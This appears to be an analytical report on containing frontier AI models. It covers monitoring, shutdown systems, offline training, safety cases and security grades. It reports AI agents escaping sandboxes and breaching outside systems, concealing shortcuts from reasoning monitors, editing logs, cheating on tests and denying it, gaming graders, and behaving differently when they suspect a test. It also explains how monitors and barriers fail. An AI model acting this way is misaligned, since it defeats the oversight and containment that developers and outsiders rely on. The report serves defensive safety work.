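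OpenAI found that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used findings from its investigation to help the monitors recognise these kinds of behaviour, so they may do worse on a new kind of attack. The company also tests the monitors with simulated attacks and audits samples of current internal activity, which should better show what they miss.

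### Google's accidental experiment

Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it is doing. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* showed how a developer can damage this source of information by mistake. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

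Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the discussed shortcuts would have made the training look successful.

The result makes sense given how reinforcement learning works. A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it in the written reasoning. The second option still earns the shortcut's high score, so training can strengthen concealment even if the model has no general aim of deceiving anyone.

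Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If a monitor finds a model planning to cheat, training the model not to write such plans is the obvious response, but it may make the monitor useless. In their 2024 checklist, Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi tried to avoid a similar problem by separating the people who test a model from those who correct its behaviour.

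One accidental run cannot show how strong the effect would be in other models, but it does show that a cleaner record of reasoning may be a bad sign. OpenAI measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's controls. The company's activation probes provide some protection because they do not depend on what the model writes. But a developer that penalised a model whenever a probe raised an alarm might lose that protection in the same way, by training the model to produce internal activity that the probe doesn't recognise.

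### From an alarm to a halt

OpenAI's August rules also set response times for alarms. The company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a concern. If the model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

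This reversed the burden of proof. In June, on-call staff let a hacking test continue because they knew where the suspicious traffic came from. Under the new rule, knowing the source would not have been enough, because the traffic was a real breach, not a false alarm. OpenAI also said it was clarifying who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it, and when staff must report a concern to more senior people.

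An hour is short compared with the time agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems in July, but it is long enough for an agent to send out stolen passwords or publish a message. OpenAI's stated goal was fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

The September 20 escape showed that the rule did not guarantee a quick stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that a person began reviewing the agent's behaviour three minutes after monitoring detected it, but the run continued for hours because the automatic shutdown failed. A deadline for deciding to stop a model does not limit how long it keeps running if the shutdown software can fail.

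OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers of the network. In November it described a new shutdown system in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It relies on the fact that a job has to keep asking the company's inference servers to run the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

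1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped.
2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the inference server checks whether it still has permission.
4. The server refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because servers temporarily store earlier permission checks to avoid repeating each one. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Stopping jobs at the inference servers also means that researchers no longer have to remember to build a stop function into each program.

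Stopping a job within 35 seconds is ample protection against the theft of weights, because a connection of one megabit per second carries about 4.4 megabytes in that time, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of a one-terabyte model. It is much weaker protection against a short, harmful message. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. If monitoring takes 15 minutes and people then take the full 30 minutes to check the alarm, the model can keep working for about 45 minutes. OpenAI now skips the human check in one case, stopping the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet.

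Control Room is itself a shared service connected to every research job that runs a model, so a flaw in it could have wide effects. OpenAI designed it so that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from frontier research jobs until it is working again. Crashing the system would therefore stop the models. Secretly changing a job's status from "terminated" to "permitted" would be more dangerous, because nothing would appear to be broken.

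Cutting off a model's output also may not stop a program the model has already started. Staff may need to shut down the container or machine running it. The system cannot control a stolen copy of the model, which would run on somebody else's servers without needing OpenAI's permission.

### Training on a stored web

In October, OpenAI went beyond restricting internet access and stopped its most advanced models from using the live internet during training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models can still practise searching for information and reading pages, but their requests now go to stored copies of the web inside the company's systems.

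A stored copy of the web is safer than a filter on live traffic because engineers can block all traffic to the internet, while a filter has to judge every request correctly. The September agent got out through a gap in such restrictions. Stored pages also protect outsiders from models that haven't broken out. An agent given only a copy of a public wiki can't fill the real one with messages.

The stored web is part of a design with three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the task from the computer it runs on, and network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company contains models during research and relies more on other safeguards as those models move into wider use.

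OpenAI gives three reasons for being strictest during research. The models have not finished safety training or review. Researchers sometimes use larger groups of agents than customers do, such as the 10,000 that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow. Training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

Once OpenAI approves a model for use by its own staff, much of this containment ends. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model would behave. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool to use Auto-Review, which checks for risky actions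 and sends them back to the employee. It continues to monitor all use of frontier models, particularly for data leaving the company.

This handover is a weak point if a model can recognise that it is working on a copy of the web. Stored pages may give it clues, such as news that stops on a particular date or forms that never return a response. The model might then behave well because it knows it cannot affect anything real, and first meet the live internet just as the strongest barriers are removed. Offline training therefore does a lot to prevent accidents during research, but good behaviour offline is limited evidence of how a model will behave once connected.

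### Setting models against their own containment

OpenAI used its strongest models to look for holes in the rebuilt environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how teams of agents with a large amount of computing power tried to reach the internet and break through the boundaries between systems.

The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated from one another. Such communication between agents allowed hundreds of them to combine their work in July. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed frontier training, and its agents continue to test them.

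Each kind of failure needs a different repair. After an escape from a virtual machine, engineers can fix the faulty part of the hypervisor and remove features that the tasks don't need, to leave less to attack. For an unexpected path to the internet, they can close the service involved and add a second block elsewhere. To stop communication between tasks, they can give each task its own copy of a service and erase any stored files when the task ends.

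Testers can make this kind of exercise harder to pass by giving agents advantages that an ordinary model in training would lack, such as the source code of the barriers or a starting position beyond the first one. If these agents still fail to escape, that is better evidence of security than a failure by agents that started from nothing. If they succeed, the test shows that a flaw exists, but not whether a model in training would have found it or how long that would have taken.

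The developer can still reasonably assume that agents have a head start, because a model may have learned parts of the company's code during training, and agents may find notes or keys that others left behind. Starting agents inside the first barrier also lets testers check whether the second one works, which they couldn't do if the first one stopped every attempt.

A test in which models search for flaws in containment shows only what those models could find with the time and computing power they had. It can't prove that containment is complete, because the next model may be better at finding flaws. Using the strongest available models helps, since they should be roughly as capable as the ones the environment has to contain.

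It also creates a problem if those models might be deceptive, because a model that finds a way out could keep it secret. Engineers can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but when an agent reports that it found nothing, they have to trust it at least in part. Developers can reduce this problem by hiding known flaws in the environment and checking whether the agents report them, or by also using human testers and models from other companies.

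### Safety cases before large runs

Someone still has to decide whether the evidence from tests and monitoring is strong enough to continue training. In late September, during the second pause, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It published early guidelines for these documents, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

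OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. It called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching those industries' rigour would be hard, because AI models show new kinds of complexity as they become more capable. Aircraft engineers can draw on long experience with similar parts to calculate when a metal part will wear out. An AI developer has much less experience with the model it is about to train, and training keeps changing that model after the company has approved the run.

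A safety case for the model in the example might claim that the model cannot reach the internet during training. The company could support the claim with the network design, containment test results and records of successful shutdown drills. A reviewer could then look for assumptions that might be wrong, such as that two barriers share no services. The safety case would be more useful than a list of the company's controls, because a list does not show how the controls work together.

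The guidelines also connect training to past failures. By November, OpenAI's policy was to investigate any safeguard failure, even if it caused no harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. This policy would have covered the message board in May, which caused no known damage outside the company.

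The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises how developers decide when their safeguards are good enough. It asks them to publish their criteria before deciding, and warns that safeguards may otherwise hold for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model. The criticism also applies to safety cases, because a company that writes the argument, chooses the standard and judges the result can always find that it has passed. Publishing the criteria in advance would let outsiders check whether the company had changed them, though it would not make the company's judgement independent.

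### What Anthropic and Google do

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). But on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues.

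Anthropic's delay comes before pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and does not normally carry out tasks with tools. This gives Anthropic time to prepare its systems before the new model exists. OpenAI's pauses came at a later stage, during reinforcement learning and tests, when models were already running commands. A developer that pauses during reinforcement learning may have to protect itself from a model that is already capable of attacking.

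Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI systems more capable. Such research could give a misaligned model a chance to influence its successors, so testing the model first makes sense. A fixed wait is easy to check and harder to shorten under commercial pressure than a promise of adequate testing. But two weeks may not be enough to discover a rare or well-hidden behaviour, and the wait itself does not require the model to pass any test. OpenAI's review before a model moves from research to staff use does depend on evidence, but it is harder to check because the company has to judge that evidence.

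Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause protects the public from people who would misuse them, but does little about a model that acts against the company while staff are using it.

Google's most distinctive practice in this area is not penalizing written reasoning. Google also reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training. The tests are useful evidence about a risk that containment alone cannot address, but less convincing if the model knew it was being tested. Google reviews safety cases before large internal deployments, much as OpenAI conducts a review before staff use.

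OpenAI has published more than the other two companies about how it contains models during training, partly because it had a major failure to explain. The extra detail makes its controls easier to criticise, but does not show whether they are stronger or weaker than its competitors'.

### What the new controls cost

The easiest drawback to measure is the extra computing power that monitoring requires. A 20% increase is substantial for a company that already uses a huge number of chips, but the figure is an estimate from August and varies widely between tasks. OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, including defending against other models, so that safeguards can improve along with the systems they guard. This could make monitoring more effective, but the guarding and guarded models could also share a weakness, as Gekker and colleagues warned about pairs of AI reviewers.

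OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and for another 11 days from September 20, and said the cost and delay to its research were great. Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks or more. The value of a pause depends on what the company does with the time. A pause in which engineers replace a dangerous shared service can be worthwhile even if it barely delays the next model.

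Offline training is less realistic than work on live websites, where a model serving customers has to deal with pages that change, services that fail and people who reply. Stored pages can't teach it all of that, and developers will have less evidence about how it behaves in those situations. OpenAI responds by testing models in stages, with staff using them internally before release, but this moves some of the risk from the research cluster to the company's real systems.

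Strict containment can also slow the research meant to make it less necessary. Safety researchers often need to run the newest models with reduced safeguards to find out what those models can do, as they did in the July tests. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products make attacks on outside systems much rarer, but a test with those protections is a poorer measure of the model's full ability. Researchers therefore need the strongest sandbox for tests in which the model has the fewest other restraints.

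OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. This reduced the delay but did not eliminate it, and many other tests of Astra were still waiting in mid-August. The delay is easier to justify for a model that has already broken through ordinary sandboxes than for a small model with no tools. OpenAI's August rules followed this distinction, applying the strictest controls to Astra and to hacking-related work.

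## Choosing a level for a model that may hide what it does

A model's security level is supposed to match how dangerous the model is, but a deceptive model can hide that danger, as the model in the chemistry test tried to do. The developer then has to choose a level without knowing how much of the evidence to believe.

### What should trigger a higher level

Most companies' thresholds depend on what a model can do. These thresholds can take effect before anything has gone wrong, but they set the security level too low if the model hides its ability or the tests are too easy. A developer can reduce this error by treating doubtful cases as dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra.

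The threshold may also be in the wrong place. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability High, not Critical, yet copies of that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The threshold may also be too vague to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision not to apply its next biology threshold to Claude Mythos 5.2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have triggered it.

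A trigger based on bad behaviour responds to the problem itself, so it seems to suit deceptive models better. It hardly separates one model from another, though, when the behaviour is very common. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A rule that raised the security level for any cheating would have raised it for all five.

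The trigger also fails when nobody notices the behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that the search missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, so a level that depended on the January incident would have risen seven months late. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

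The third possibility is to base the level on where the model works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. The same model can do more damage with access to a company's source code than in a chat window. Anthropic already varies its safeguards in this way. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

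A model cannot lower this kind of level by behaving well, which is a large advantage. However, the developer has to know the actual setting. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the test's instructions to Claude described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Controls chosen for an offline test would have been too weak for the test that took place.

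A model's abilities and the setting it is used in are therefore a better starting point for choosing a level than its behaviour, because the model has less influence over them. Evidence about its behaviour can then raise or lower the level, but a developer first needs to know how far to trust a good test result.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of models of some kind are deceptive. A developer tests them for honesty. Honest models pass 99% of the time, and deceptive ones, which are good at recognising the test, pass 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is deceptive once it has passed:

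P(deceptive | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.095 ÷ 0.986 ≈ 9.6%

The developer started at 10%, so it has learned almost nothing. If deceptive models passed only 20% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.020 ÷ 0.911, or about 2.2%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 models, 100 of them deceptive.

| Invented example | Deceptive models pass 95% of the time | Deceptive models pass 20% of the time |
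|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models that pass | 95 | 20 |
| Honest models that pass | 891 | 891 |
| Chance that a model that passed is deceptive | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Deceptive models that fail | 5 | 80 |
| Honest models that fail | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that a model that failed is deceptive | 36% | 90% |

Honest models do equally well on both tests, so the better test is the one that deceptive models pass less often. A developer can measure that only with models it knows to be deceptive. Researchers can build such models deliberately, as Anthropic did in its *Sleeper Agents* study, but a model that became deceptive on its own might be better at hiding the deception.

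Ten passes in a row on a weak test would lower the probability from 10% to about 6.9% if the results were independent. The actual drop is probably smaller, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise nine more like it.

Even on the weak test, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. A failure raises the probability that the model is deceptive from 10% to 36%, while a pass lowers it by less than half a percentage point. This is the main argument for letting bad behaviour raise a level more easily than good behaviour lowers it. The drawback is that honest models can be moved up too, since nine of the 14 models in the table that fail the weak test are honest.

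### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the most capable models now normally recognise tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

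A careful and honest model might raise the possibility that it is in a test and then carry on as before. The 96% also comes from a single test, so it does not show how often the model has such thoughts during ordinary work.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the other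 test results for the awareness.

In a small outside experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

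The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It used one environment and the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a fivefold drop from adding a single sentence is hard to dismiss. A developer that ran only the version with the label would report that the model is much more honest than it is without the label.

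peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 had seemed so honest that the first explanation for several failures was a fault in the automatic grader. On a closer look, the model had said its solution used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

These findings make Anthropic's most encouraging result harder to interpret. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

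Because the barriers were deliberately weak, the test measures how willing a model is to cross a boundary, not whether it could break a strong one. The fall from 39% to 3.1% has two possible explanations. Training may have made the model less willing to cross boundaries, or the model may have become better at noticing when an opportunity was staged. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Both explanations are probably partly true. A developer could learn more by running the same scenarios with more and fewer signs of a test and comparing the rates.

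Even if the 3.1% is accurate, about 310 of every 10,000 agents given one such opportunity would take it. Ordinary tasks offer fewer such opportunities than a test designed to present them, but OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on one set of tasks in July.

A model's belief that it is in a test does not excuse what it does there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning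 describes the situation as simulated.

Outsiders have had limited ways to check how a developer interprets such evidence. In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who see only the company's report cannot discover test results it leaves out.

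### The December 2026 cyber range

Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model can pretend to be unable to break into a network. A success is much harder to fake, since testers can check whether the model broke in. The result that AISI published on December 1, 2026 is therefore unusually firm evidence.

AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks) so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for models to find.

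| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes out of 12 do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it had been among the models that broke into Hugging Face less than five months earlier.

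The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

These conditions are closer to reality for a developer worried about its own model. Researchers often run models without safeguards during tests, and a model in a research cluster already has some access to the company's systems. If the developer's monitoring works, the only unrealistic condition should be the absence of defenders.

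### Which of RAND's attackers the model resembles

A model does not fit neatly into any of RAND's classes of attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than a fifth of the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur, the weakest attacker, but no ordinary amateur could break into a hardened network for that price. The third class, a team of professionals with $1 million, could afford almost 6,000 such runs. A model that escaped inside a research cluster might not need money at all, because it could use the developer's own chips.

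Skill and access are better guides. The range result supports treating the model as at least a professional team with insider access, the attacker SL3 should stop. The models' original security research suggests a stronger attacker, closer to the state operations SL4 should stop. But a state can also bribe staff, plant employees and enter buildings, and the range tested none of those abilities. A reasonable choice is to apply SL4's controls to networks, software and outgoing data, and SL3's to buildings and staff. This is a judgement, since AISI did not assign the model to a RAND class.

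Other tests suggest that the model is not yet as capable as the strongest attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the earlier Astra model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because GPT-6.2 Astra is the stronger model and Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened".

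In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. In evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51%. Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, so it might lose to a competent security team.

It is unknown how soon such a team would have noticed the attacks on Zero Energy. In the fastest run, an alarm within 15 minutes, like OpenAI's in September, would have left defenders about five hours to respond. But OpenAI's alarm in July took eleven and a half days, long enough for nearly 18 runs of median length in a row. With defenders present, the model might also have worked more slowly to avoid notice, or attacked the monitoring first.

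Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that where such gaps exist, a claim about how a system will perform in use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. To claim that its security team would stop the model, a developer needs evidence about the model's skill, its ability to hide and the team's speed. The range provides strong evidence about skill but none about the other two, so it does not show whether the team would stop the model. Until someone tests this, the barriers have to hold without help from the team.

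### Should good behaviour lower a level?

Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one, which suggests that bad behaviour should raise a model's level but good behaviour alone should not lower it. This rule would have helped OpenAI in June 2026, after agents broke into the package mirror. Raising the level of every model in the hacking tests would have put those models behind stronger barriers, or kept the tests from resuming until such barriers existed.

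The rule is also sensible for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic would not loosen the model's sandbox in response to the 3.1% result, since the model may have recognised the test. The company would lose some convenience if the improvement is real, but it would still have the stronger sandbox if it is not.

The rule works badly if every failure counts as "bad behaviour". An honest model in the invented example fails 1% of tests by accident. After 100 independent tests, it has a 63% chance of having failed at least one, so a rule without exceptions would eventually raise the level of most honest models. It would also have treated all five of AISI's cheating models alike. A developer can avoid this by raising the level only for serious conduct, such as a model crossing a security boundary, altering records or lying about its actions, and by trying to reproduce the behaviour before making the increase permanent.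 The stricter controls should apply while the developer investigates.

The rule is also too strict if good behaviour can never count. A pass on the stronger of the two invented tests cuts the chance of deception from 10% to 2.2%, which is evidence worth using. Good behaviour should therefore count towards a lower level, but only if the developer has shown that the test catches most deceptive models, including models that try to recognise when they are being tested.

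A developer can also lower a model's security level for reasons that do not depend on the model's honesty. The developer might remove the model's tools, move the model to a network with no outside connection, or replace it with a much less capable one. These changes reduce the harm the model can do even if it is deceptive.

### An illustrative grid

The two tables below illustrate how ability, evidence and setting could determine controls. They are built from published controls, but no developer uses them in this form. The first table bases a model's initial grade on what the model can do. Serious bad behaviour raises the grade by one step, and clean results lower it by one step only if the tests have caught deliberately deceptive models.

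| What the model can do | Clean results on proven tests | Clean results on unproven tests | Confirmed concealment or boundary crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot attack ordinary software | Basic | Basic | Guarded |
| Finds and exploits flaws in ordinary software | Basic | Guarded | Sealed |
| Breaks into hardened networks, or the developer cannot rule this out | Guarded | Sealed | Sealed |

"Basic" means ordinary company security, a software container for the model's code, and logs that the model cannot edit. The second table lists the controls for the two higher grades in each setting.

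| Setting and grade | Weight access | Tools | Network | Monitoring | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, guarded | Restricted interfaces; two people approve copies | Code runs in a virtual machine | Internal services only; other traffic blocked by default | Automated review of commands and reasoning | Staff can stop any job |
| Training, sealed | Weights in an enclave, with the model's code outside it | Only what the task needs; keys expire with the task | Stored web pages; no route to the internet | Checks on every token | Automatic if the model reaches the internet |
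| Testing, guarded | As in training | Attack tools only if the test needs them | Simulated targets; staff check for outside routes first | Every run, with safeguards on or off | At the first action against an outsider |
| Testing, sealed | As in training | A separate copy of each service for each task | A physically separate network | Every token; records kept outside the test network | Automatic; models stop if the shutdown system fails |
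| Staff use, guarded | None through staff accounts | Coding tools, with review of risky actions | Approved sites and internal systems | All commands and available reasoning | User or security team |
| Staff use, sealed | None | The model proposes changes and a person carries them out | No direct connection to internal systems | As guarded, with human review of every proposal | Automatic after a serious alarm |
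| Release, guarded | Weights stay on the developer's servers | Limits on high-risk tools | Customer controls what the agent can reach | Misuse classifiers and account reviews | Developer can cut off a job or account |
| Release, sealed | As guarded, with hardware limits on output | Vetted organisations only | Customer isolates the agent from critical systems | As guarded, with stricter refusals for risky accounts | Developer can withdraw the model from everyone |

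The company in the earlier example has a model that writes and tests software. The model can exploit flaws in ordinary programs and has passed the company's honesty tests, but nobody has tried those tests on a deceptive model. The model's grade is guarded. In training, its code runs in a virtual machine with an internal package mirror and no general internet access.

Monitoring logs show that the model edited a log to hide a failed attempt to reach another machine. Staff reproduce the behaviour, and the grade rises to sealed. The company moves the weights into an enclave, replaces web access with stored pages, gives each task its own temporary keys and turns on automatic shutdown. Even if the company then trains the model until the log editing stops, the grade stays the same, because the model may have learned only to avoid detection. A successor trained from the same weights would inherit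 the grade for the same reason.

The company must make another decision before its engineers can use the model in their daily work, because the model would gain access to internal systems. OpenAI already has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model. Under the grid, passing such an evaluation would not be enough to give a sealed model direct access. Engineers could still ask it to write a change to a program, but they would have to read the change and run it themselves.

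The grid is stricter than current practice in some places. OpenAI has publicly released models that it rates Critical, relying on safeguards such as broader refusals for accounts it considers higher risk. Those safeguards address misuse by customers, while the sealed grade also accounts for the possibility that a model might act on its own. A company that considers this possibility remote would reasonably choose looser controls for release than for research.

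The monitoring column may need the most frequent revision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If reading a model's reasoning becomes less useful, the sealed grade will have to rely more on its network and weight controls.

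### Objections

One objection is that grades would never come down. Companies add controls after each incident and rarely have a strong reason to remove them, so every capable model would end up under the strictest controls. The grid lets a developer lower a grade, but only by using tests that have caught deceptive models, and those tests may take years to develop. Until then, a developer could review each raised grade on a fixed date and publish what evidence would justify lowering it.

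Developers can also make controls less burdensome without trusting the model more. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If so, the company made its filters more precise. It could do the same for containment, for instance by giving the model a good stored copy of the web instead of no web access at all.

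The rule also burdens harmless models. In the invented example, most of the models that failed the weaker test were honest but would still have faced stricter controls. A sealed model can still write software, answer questions and solve mathematical problems. The controls most restrict tasks that need live websites or direct access to company systems, which are also the tasks in which a deceptive model could do the most damage. Models that cannot attack ordinary software would mostly stay at the basic grade.

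This defence is weaker when competitors use looser controls. A company that isolates an honest model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its controls then protect nobody outside the company. Common minimum standards would reduce this problem, but mistakes in those standards would be harder to correct.

The hardest objection to strict controls is that they slow safety research. That may also make the controls harder to relax, because the research produces the proven tests that would justify relaxing them. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations may become harder, so delaying safety research also carries risk.

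A developer can give safety researchers first access to its sealed environments, as OpenAI did with its rebuilt ones, and let them start with smaller models that need only basic controls. But it should not exempt their experiments from containment. In AISI's July exercise, agents acted against real people because the test had internet access, even though the exercise was safety research. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It still ran the Zero Energy tests in November, with the models' safeguards off, against a simulated network.
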